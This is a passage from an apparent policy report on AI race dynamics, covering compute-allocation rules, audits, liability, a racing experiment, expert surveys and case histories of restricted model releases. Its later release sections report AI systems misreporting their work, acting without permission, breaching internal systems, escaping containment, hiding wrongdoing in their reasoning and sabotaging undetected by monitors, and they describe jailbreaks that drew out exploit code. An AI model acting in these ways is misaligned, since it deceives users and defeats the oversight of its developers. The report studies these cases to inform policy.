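A minimum safety share works much better when combined with a limit on research. The AI Futures Project suggested reserving 25 percent of computing power for safety and 70 percent for outside customers, which leaves 5 percent for capability. In a similar case from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, with safety at 25 percent and research at 7.7 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 16 percent and the takeoff lasts 30 months.

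A limit that only stops research shares from rising also helps. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the research share stays at 50 percent and the computing power for safety comes from customers' share, mostly early in the takeoff. The risk falls to 51 percent, slightly lower than with a 25 percent safety share in an unrestricted race. Customers lose services worth 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff.

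A rule that requires developers to reserve computing power for safety research has to stop them from labeling capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposed that developers publish the code and results they produce with this computing power, with limited exceptions. A company that used it to improve its models would then pay the full cost of the research but share the benefit with its competitors.

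### Publishing every finding

In Gan's model, developers that immediately publish all their capability findings slow down as much as they would under a common rule. They all work from the same technology, so none can get ahead and speed no longer improves anyone's chance of the prize. The hazard externality also disappears. If one developer's extra research brings the common finish forward by a third of a month, that developer adds a third of *V* to the shared hazard and gains a third of *r*. It therefore weighs *V* against *r*, as the industry would.

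*Racing to the Precipice* found that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, but its teams learn only how strong their rivals are, while Gan's developers receive the technology itself.

Real publication would fall short of this. Developers that publish after a delay keep their head start until then and have a reason to speed up any research they keep private. Foreign competitors can read whatever is published. A leading developer would also have little reason to start publishing, since it would be giving away its chance of the prize.

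### Why audits alone do not slow the race

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concluded that the accord will not slow the race. An audit changes neither the number of developers nor the prize, so the threshold for accepting a month's delay stays at 8.3 percent.

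Audits could still reduce the risk by making safety research more effective, though developers would again respond by speeding up. If each month of safety research produced 25 percent more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at the old pace. But developers would raise their research share to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

The model leaves out the main way audits might slow a race, which is letting developers respond to what the auditors find. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes such responses between two countries that have agreed to pause. If one country catches the other secretly advancing, it can restart its own program. In the paper's example, a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

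Even then, the agreement may not last. As computing power grows during the pause, the country that is behind needs less time to overtake the other in secret: 12 months at the start and under 6 after two years. More frequent inspections can make up for this, but after about 19 months they cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of inspection extends this limit to about 32 months. The 32 percent figure and both time limits depend on national payoffs that Gan chose for illustration. The drop in the time needed to overtake follows instead from his assumptions about how fast computing power grows and how much the country behind learns from the leader.

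### Changing the reward for speed

Reducing the advantage of being first can lower the risk nearly as much as a moderate common rule. If *κ* is half as large, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds by about 1.6 instead of 2.5. Developers then choose a research share of 8 percent, and the risk is 49 percent, compared with 47 percent under the best common rule that allows at most 12 months' delay. Gan suggested that a lead matters less when customers can easily switch to a later model, so rules that make switching easier might help.

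Making each developer take into account all the danger that its research adds to the industry has a larger effect. The threshold falls to 2.75 percent, the research share to 3.1 percent and the risk to 33 percent, even though the prize still rewards speed. Liability is meant to work this way, but the catastrophe in this model destroys every developer, so a court could not collect damages afterward. Developers would have to pay earlier, for example through premiums for compulsory insurance.

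The number of developers also matters. With two, the research share is 11 percent and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, developers put everything except their safety share into research, and the risk is 81 percent. These figures are for an industry whose total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each extra developer adds its own danger, research shares can fall as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

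### How much depends on the inputs

Gan repeated the calculation with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing threshold is then 1.7 percent, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest for the prize also accounts for less of the difference, though its share depends on whether one removes it before or after the hazard externality. In the original case, its share is 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if it is removed second, an average of 65 percent. In the lower-risk case, the average is 44 percent, so the externality matters more than the prize.

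The model no longer fits if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, because a month's delay is then worth so little that developers would put more than 50 percent into research even without a prize for speed. Gan noted that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys did not ask about a full-speed takeoff, for which the risk should be higher, but a developer that believed the full-speed risk was that low would race for reasons other than the prize.

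The fit also fails if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes 50 percent a stable choice. A short takeoff makes each month more dangerous, so finishing sooner avoids more risk. With a nine-month takeoff and rivals at 50 percent, a developer would do better by almost stopping or racing flat out. If *κ* stays at 0.075, all three developers race flat out and the risk is 77 percent, so a short takeoff doesn't remove the problem.

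The benefit of any slowdown depends on whether safety research works. If the research produced no knowledge, delay would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous models, and developers would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule. The combined limits on research and safety described above would then raise the risk by about 5 percentage points. Gan inferred the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's 40 percent figure by assuming that figure was the result of a 12-month pause. That was his modeling choice, and nobody has measured the actual productivity.

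The model fixes safety effort because its developers place no value on customers and would otherwise move all of the customers' computing power into safety. Leaving out revenue also understates the drawbacks of a very slow common rule, since no developer runs out of money during a 69-month takeoff. Revenue could push real companies either way, because they would keep more computing power for customers but would also want better models to sell sooner.

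The calculation also leaves out foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. *Agreements Have a Clock* adds such a rival and finds that the leading country needs a research share of about 0.86 percent to be sure of staying ahead, 14 times what the common rule allows. Some domestic limits can even increase the danger worldwide. For example, a cap on monthly risk slows the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when a foreign rival with very capable models but less safety knowledge can catch up.

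## Experiments with players and surveys of experts

Experiments can check whether people respond to a rival as the models assume. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (published in July 2026) through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. 340 people finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules.

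The players were in their late twenties on average, and 44 percent came from South Africa. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on the outcome of the race and on a short gambling task that measured appetite for risk.

### The rules of the race

Each player ran a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. At the end, the player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

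Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The maximum risk, for a player who was unsafe in every round, was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Being unsafe in half the rounds halved that risk. The loser kept the points from each round.

The table shows a player's expected points over nine rounds, the average length, when the maximum risk is 60 percent.

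| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

If players had to choose one of these two strategies for the whole race, the game would be a stag hunt, as it would at 90 percent. At 10 percent, speed gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does.

### What the players did

On average, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90 percent group would be safer than the 60 percent group. The two groups hardly differed, even though raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent cuts the expected earnings of two always-unsafe players by three quarters. This is discouraging for mechanisms such as liability, which also rely on the threat of an uncertain future loss.

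The gap between the 10 percent group and the other two was about a third of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small, and the difference in risk may not have caused it. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved, and South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In an analysis that controls for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, the risk level has no statistically clear effect. Appetite for risk didn't predict players' choices either.

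The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were roughly twice as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 67 percent. The researchers found this while exploring the data, after their planned hypotheses had failed. In their planned statistical model, which accounts for lasting differences between pairs, the association was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from pairs in which both players chose Unsafe throughout.

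The evidence that falling behind makes players take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again than those who were behind.

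The rules also gave trailing players a reason to take risks. Since only winners could suffer a setback, an unsafe move could not hurt a trailing player unless it helped that player catch up. A real developer that is behind has no such protection from a disaster.

### Four strategies

Fernández Domingos and Han tried to reproduce the behavior with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. As in Han's earlier models, strategies spread through a population when they earn more than others. The always-unsafe strategy does best at a maximum risk of 10 percent, the copier that starts unsafe does best at 60 percent, and the copier that starts safe does best at 90 percent.

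Unconditional safety never lasts in this model, because a rival that plays unsafe once and then copies its opponent stays half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, one unsafe move in nine rounds brings only a 10 percent chance of a setback. A player that starts safe and then copies its rival does well at high risk because, against an unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind, loses the race and so avoids the danger.

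*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that when earnings strongly determine which strategies spread, the model predicts unsafe play 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels. Real players' behavior was far from these predictions. The model fits it only if earnings matter much less and players often switch strategy at random, so the model captures the direction of the differences better than it explains individual choices.

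Pham and colleagues also sorted the human players into four groups by how they played. Half started aggressively and tended to match their rival's moves, and 39 percent started cautiously. Fewer than 6 percent were in a group distinguished by its attempts to catch up. The groups overlap a good deal, but they also suggest that players copied their rivals more often than they tried to catch up.

The same researchers had AI models play the game, including in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, made unsafe choices 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. When the instructions described its company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, unsafe play ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for one of Google's Gemini models.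 Because the results vary so much with the model and the instructions, AI players are a poor substitute for people, and even more so for companies.

### Restraining only the leader or only the laggards

If rivals copy what they see, a rule that applies only to the most capable developer should make them somewhat more careful too. They also have one less reason to take risks as the gap narrows. This fits Gan's calculation, in which the rivals of a developer that slows down also slow down, though by much less. The benefit may end when a rival takes the lead, because the restrained company is then behind and has a strong reason to want the rule lifted.

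A rule that restricts only the developers who are behind has a different weakness. If it makes them test more, the leader may see that they are being careful and feel less pressure to rush. But if it only limits their computing power, they fall further behind without becoming safer, and skipping tests is one of the few ways left to catch up. The experiment therefore gives some support for requiring the same tests of every developer, and for making sure rivals can see that a restrained leader is being cautious.

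That is an inference from associations, since no group in the experiment played under either kind of rule. Unlike volunteers playing for a few pounds, a company's board answers to shareholders, takes advice and has months to decide. These differences could make it more cautious than the volunteers or more afraid of losing.

### Agreements in a role-playing game

Players in the July experiment could not talk to each other or make promises, so the experiment did not test the voluntary commitments that Han and colleagues modeled. Fernández Domingos and Han suggested testing commitments, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns next.

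The role-playing game Intelligence Rising offers less rigorous evidence on agreements. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and technology companies. Each turn, they negotiate and decide how to use their research capacity, and they can keep some actions secret. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance, so they were closer to the real decision-makers than Prolific volunteers.

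Company teams generally stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own research. They put most of their effort into capability and turned to safety near the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The person running the game could then ask each team in secret whether it would comply. Cheating was harder the more work the teams had put into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated anyway.

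These findings are the recollections of three people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the rules so that companies race ahead unless governments act, so the racing is partly a product of the design. The cheating is more informative because players chose it, but people may break a promise more readily in a game that ends the same afternoon.

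### What experts believe

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries, conducted between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds. The experts considered 24 risks and rated the severity only of those they knew about. For each risk they rated, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses.

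Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as before, compared with about 21 percent for each of the other two. Competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices when the whole panel picked its three greatest concerns from the full list.

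With "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7 percent, one of the largest drops in the study. The experts apparently think racing is easier to curb than most of the dangers they rated as equally severe. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify these efforts, so each expert may have imagined a different policy.

The panel assigned most of the responsibility for nearly all the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable, which means the experts perceived the hazard externality.

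The percentages measure what the panelists believe, and the panelists probably worry more than most. Some experts nominated themselves, and of the 826 whose invitations the researchers could track, only a fifth completed the survey. Only 68 panelists listed competitive dynamics as an area they knew about, and nine worked for frontier AI companies. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The panel may even include people who build race models, since Han is one of the study's authors and many of the authors served on the panel.

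Evidence on public opinion is similar. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. The essay credits an AI agent with finding the figure. Unlike the employees' statement of July 2026, the survey also counts people who disagree, but the result doesn't show which limits Americans would support or what they would give up for them.

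### An insurer owned by developers

Saeri and colleagues mention regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency rules as ways to make developers bear more of the harm they cause, but they did not ask the panel which remedies would work. One anonymous expert suggested in a written comment that developers could form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers, and use it to police each other, set minimum standards and work together on safety research. The expert thought this would take only "a little bit of coordination", with governments helping competitors share information about incidents, but was less sure about the international level.

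A mutual insurer would make one developer's accident expensive for its rivals. Suppose five developers share all claims equally and one of them carelessly causes $10 billion of damage. Each pays $2 billion, so the other four lose $8 billion between them. They therefore have a strong reason to inspect a rival's model before its release, and as members they could demand access.

Equal sharing also means that the careless developer pays $2 billion instead of $10 billion, so the mutual would have to charge riskier members more or refuse to cover them. Refusal is a serious threat only if the law or large customers require insurance, since otherwise a developer in a hurry can leave. Competition authorities would also want to know whether five rivals were using shared standards to keep out a sixth. And a mutual can pay no more than its members can raise, so most of the cost of a catastrophe would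 still fall on everyone else.

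## Case records of staged, restricted and withheld releases

Developers have delayed or restricted the release of finished models several times since 2019, and they had far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment do. The developers wrote most of the records of these decisions themselves, and calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

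In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a user's text with fluent paragraphs. It came in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. OpenAI at first published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

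During those nine months, OpenAI looked for misuse, found little, and worked with outside researchers who studied the model. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model, so the full model's fake news was only slightly more convincing than that of the version before it. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could train GPT-2 further on their own texts to produce propaganda.

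Others copied the model before OpenAI had finished releasing it. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, trained their own version of the full model with about $50,000 of cloud computing and put it online more than two months before OpenAI released the original. From then on, OpenAI's delay gave little protection against anyone willing to use the copy.

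The copy made a model of the full size available, and OpenAI still found little misuse. That suggests OpenAI had overestimated the immediate danger, although the earlier months may have given people time to prepare. The case provides little evidence about competitive pressure, because OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019 and gave GPT-2 away.

A developer that stages a release also chooses who sees the model early, and testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should choose the testers instead. In the main cases since then, developers have kept most of that choice, and the US government has recently taken part in it.

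### Access through a company's own servers

OpenAI could not take GPT-2 back once people had downloaded it. In 2020, the company kept GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, on its own servers. Users sent requests over the internet and received only the model's answers. Most frontier developers now sell access to their best models this way.

Offering a model through an API lets the developer record requests, refuse some of them and ban users. The developer can also add safeguards after release or switch the model off. It can give different users different functions, so that a hospital's security team gets help that an anonymous customer does not. Because the developer can charge for each request, it has a commercial reason to keep this control.

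A developer controls access to a model only as long as the weights, the file of learned parameters, stay on its servers. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same paper estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks to several years. Anyone with the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it.

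A rival's published weights also limit what staging can achieve. If another company offers a downloadable model with the same dangerous ability, the leader's restrictions no longer keep that ability from anyone. A staged release can therefore give society no more extra time than the leader's lead over the best downloadable model.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave organizations that maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Attackers could use the same skill to break into systems, so Anthropic used its lead to give these organizations time to repair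 their software before other companies had similar models.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organizations get Mythos Preview |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends the program to about 150 more organizations |
| June 9 | Vetted partners get Mythos 5, and the public gets Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards |
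| June 12 | Nobody outside Anthropic, after a US government order |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| July 1 | The public gets Fable 5 back |
| August 21 | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, without access to the model itself |
| October 6 | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access |

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. They were finding flaws faster than anyone could check, report and repair them, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Attackers can exploit a known flaw until users install a fix, so a head start of a few months may be too short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

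Anthropic restricted access to Fable 5 by type of request. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation, and if a request looks dangerous, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic told Fortune that at least 95 percent of sessions ran entirely on Fable (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Most customers therefore got nearly all the benefit of the new model two months after its restricted launch.

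The timing of the release deserves some suspicion. On June 2 Anthropic had written that it, and as far as it knew every other developer, had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for general access. It released Fable 5 a week later. Nolan noted that the company had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public shortly before the launch. An Anthropic product manager attributed the release to growing confidence in the safeguards, and some evidence supports this. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the preceding month, and testers inside and outside the company, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours trying to break them. But Anthropic both set the condition for release and decided when it had been met.

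In August, Anthropic added a narrower form of access. Customers of its Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan a body of code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't talk to the model or ask it to write an attack. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk because a user can steer the model toward something harmful. With this approach, a developer can sell a model's work even if it considers direct access too dangerous.

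Critics saw the launch as a familiar sales technique. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared it with the launch of GPT-2 and pointed out that society had adjusted to the more capable models that followed GPT-2. But the evidence of danger is better this time, because OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 were mostly predictions, whereas Mythos Preview found real flaws in OpenBSD and other software. Maintainers have since fixed the ones Anthropic described.

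Competitors adopted similar restrictions. OpenAI launched a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and offered it to a large group of partners, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*. The consultancy Futurum observed in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* that by September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all restricting their most capable hacking tools to vetted users. These restrictions are the best example so far of the "Race to the Top" that Amodei described. They are also easy to copy, because each company can still sell a safeguarded version to everyone else.

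### A voluntary review before release

On June 2, 2026, the day Anthropic expanded its program, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the order was his administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design a review. The National Security Agency runs a classified test of a model's hacking ability, and a model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

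Participation is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that it doesn't authorize a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the wait before a public release can still exceed 30 days, because partners get access after the government and before the public.

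Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. It also lets the government widen or narrow the review without telling the public, a concern that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) raised. A small developer is likely to find the secrecy harder to deal with than a large one, because it can't tell from published rules whether its next model will need a review and may have less money to cover a 30-day wait.

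A voluntary review leaves the reward for speed unchanged, since a rival can skip it and reach customers first. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether the government might use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions from developers. Ten days after the order, the government showed it had other ways to apply pressure.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online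 after a two-week government standoff*, published in Fortune (Bove 2026), confirms the withdrawal. The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, that is, get around their safeguards with cleverly worded requests.

The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. They had induced Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that lets people download its models.

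If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal did little to stop attackers, because they could use Kimi instead. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily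 others could discover them. A government could use such a scale to distinguish a minor failure from one that justifies withdrawing a model.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to help with testing. Bove noted that the company was preparing to go public and that investors would worry about a government able to turn off its models at will. Investors' demand for growth usually pushes companies to release faster, but here it gave Anthropic a reason to accept a review, because an unexpected shutdown after launch could hurt the share price more than a short delay before it.

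The episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But the directive applied only to Anthropic, while OpenAI continued to sell GPT-5.5, which in Anthropic's tests had found the same flaws. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process that applies equally to every frontier developer. That would at least prevent rivals from benefiting when one company's model is suspended.

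### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI dropped

OpenAI was in a similar position to Anthropic in August 2026, when it paused parts of its work on a new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had breached some of its internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the pause as possibly the first time a frontier developer had publicly slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

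The company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* took this as a sign that containing such models may require slower training. A pause in training, unlike a delayed release, slows the growth of capability, at least for a while.

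On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got it first so they could repair their software. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying users were due to get it within days.

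On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

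OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready, which is stronger evidence of caution than a promise would be. But the product would have been unreliable, and customers dislike an assistant that lies about its work or uses their accounts without asking. Competition already rewards developers for fixing such faults, so the decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that pleased its customers and endangered only other people.

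OpenAI also had other new models to sell in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna had come out the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The company said it would focus on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. It released one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

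### What waiting cost

Anthropic seems to have lost little by restricting Mythos Preview. In May, midway between the restricted launch and the public release of Fable 5, the company raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. It had promised early users up to $100 million in free use, less than 1 percent of its revenue for the first half of 2026. After the free use, users paid $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) they sent and $125 per million the model produced, five times the standard price of Opus 4.8.

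In the two-developer example, selling restricted access raises the payoff for being careful alone from 0. Anthropic could charge so much because nobody else sold anything comparable. The price may also reflect the high cost of running Mythos Preview, in which case a small group of users suited the company anyway.

Two other cases suggest that waiting is harder when a rival is close or ahead. Anthropic delayed its first Claude just before ChatGPT appeared, and the delay was costly. In September 2026, OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative from Anthropic, according to Semafor, and planned to give paying users access only days after businesses. Anthropic had taken nine weeks. OpenAI may have needed less time because its safeguards were ready after it slowed the model's release for testing, but a shorter gap is also what we would expect under competitive pressure.

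The premium for restricted access has since disappeared. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 and $40 per million tokens for vetted organizations, the same as the public price for Fable 5.2. A developer can't count on restricted sales to pay for a long delay once competitors offer similar models.

A developer that shortens its tests to beat a rival is unlikely to announce it, so the record probably makes restraint look more common than it is.

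### Models kept for internal use

A developer can keep training its next model while it delays a release. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and had introduced Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 by the end of November. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra and moved on to a more capable model. While customers wait, the company's own researchers can use the new model immediately, including to develop its successor. The developer therefore still gets part of the benefit of being first.

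Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than any they had released. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be released safely, and tests had shown that they were difficult or impossible to contain. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check the details, but the companies have shown publicly what some unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

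Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't prevent the model from doing harm on its own. Mills reported that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A model that helps with research needs access to code and computers, which gives it more opportunities to cause damage. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that, to improve security, the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model.

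OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier. For Astra and similar models, it introduced stricter isolation, encrypted the copies saved during training, and required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. It also monitors everything the models do internally, including the reasoning they write out before acting. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this written reasoning and less likely to reveal wrongdoing in it. When testers told Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes do so undetected by the monitors. Overall, though, OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules.

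Internal use also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. It lengthens the lag between development and deployment, which can make joint pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing their best models, each would know less about the other's progress. Customers and independent researchers would lose the chance to find faults that the companies missed.

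Mills says employees disagree about what to do. Some think the control problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep the strongest models internal and sell only products that use them in the background, much as Claude Security does with Mythos 5. That would protect revenue, so investors might accept it. It would also leave the developer free to keep training and using stronger models, and a government review due to begin 30 days before release might never happen.

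## What safety frameworks promise and when they allow exceptions

Safety frameworks are policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. They may set conditions for training and internal use as well as for release, so they can cover models that never leave the company. Developers write these policies themselves and can change them.

### One model from test to decision

Suppose Alpha, from the two-developer example, follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) while training a model. The model reaches the framework's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to people with only basic training who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon.

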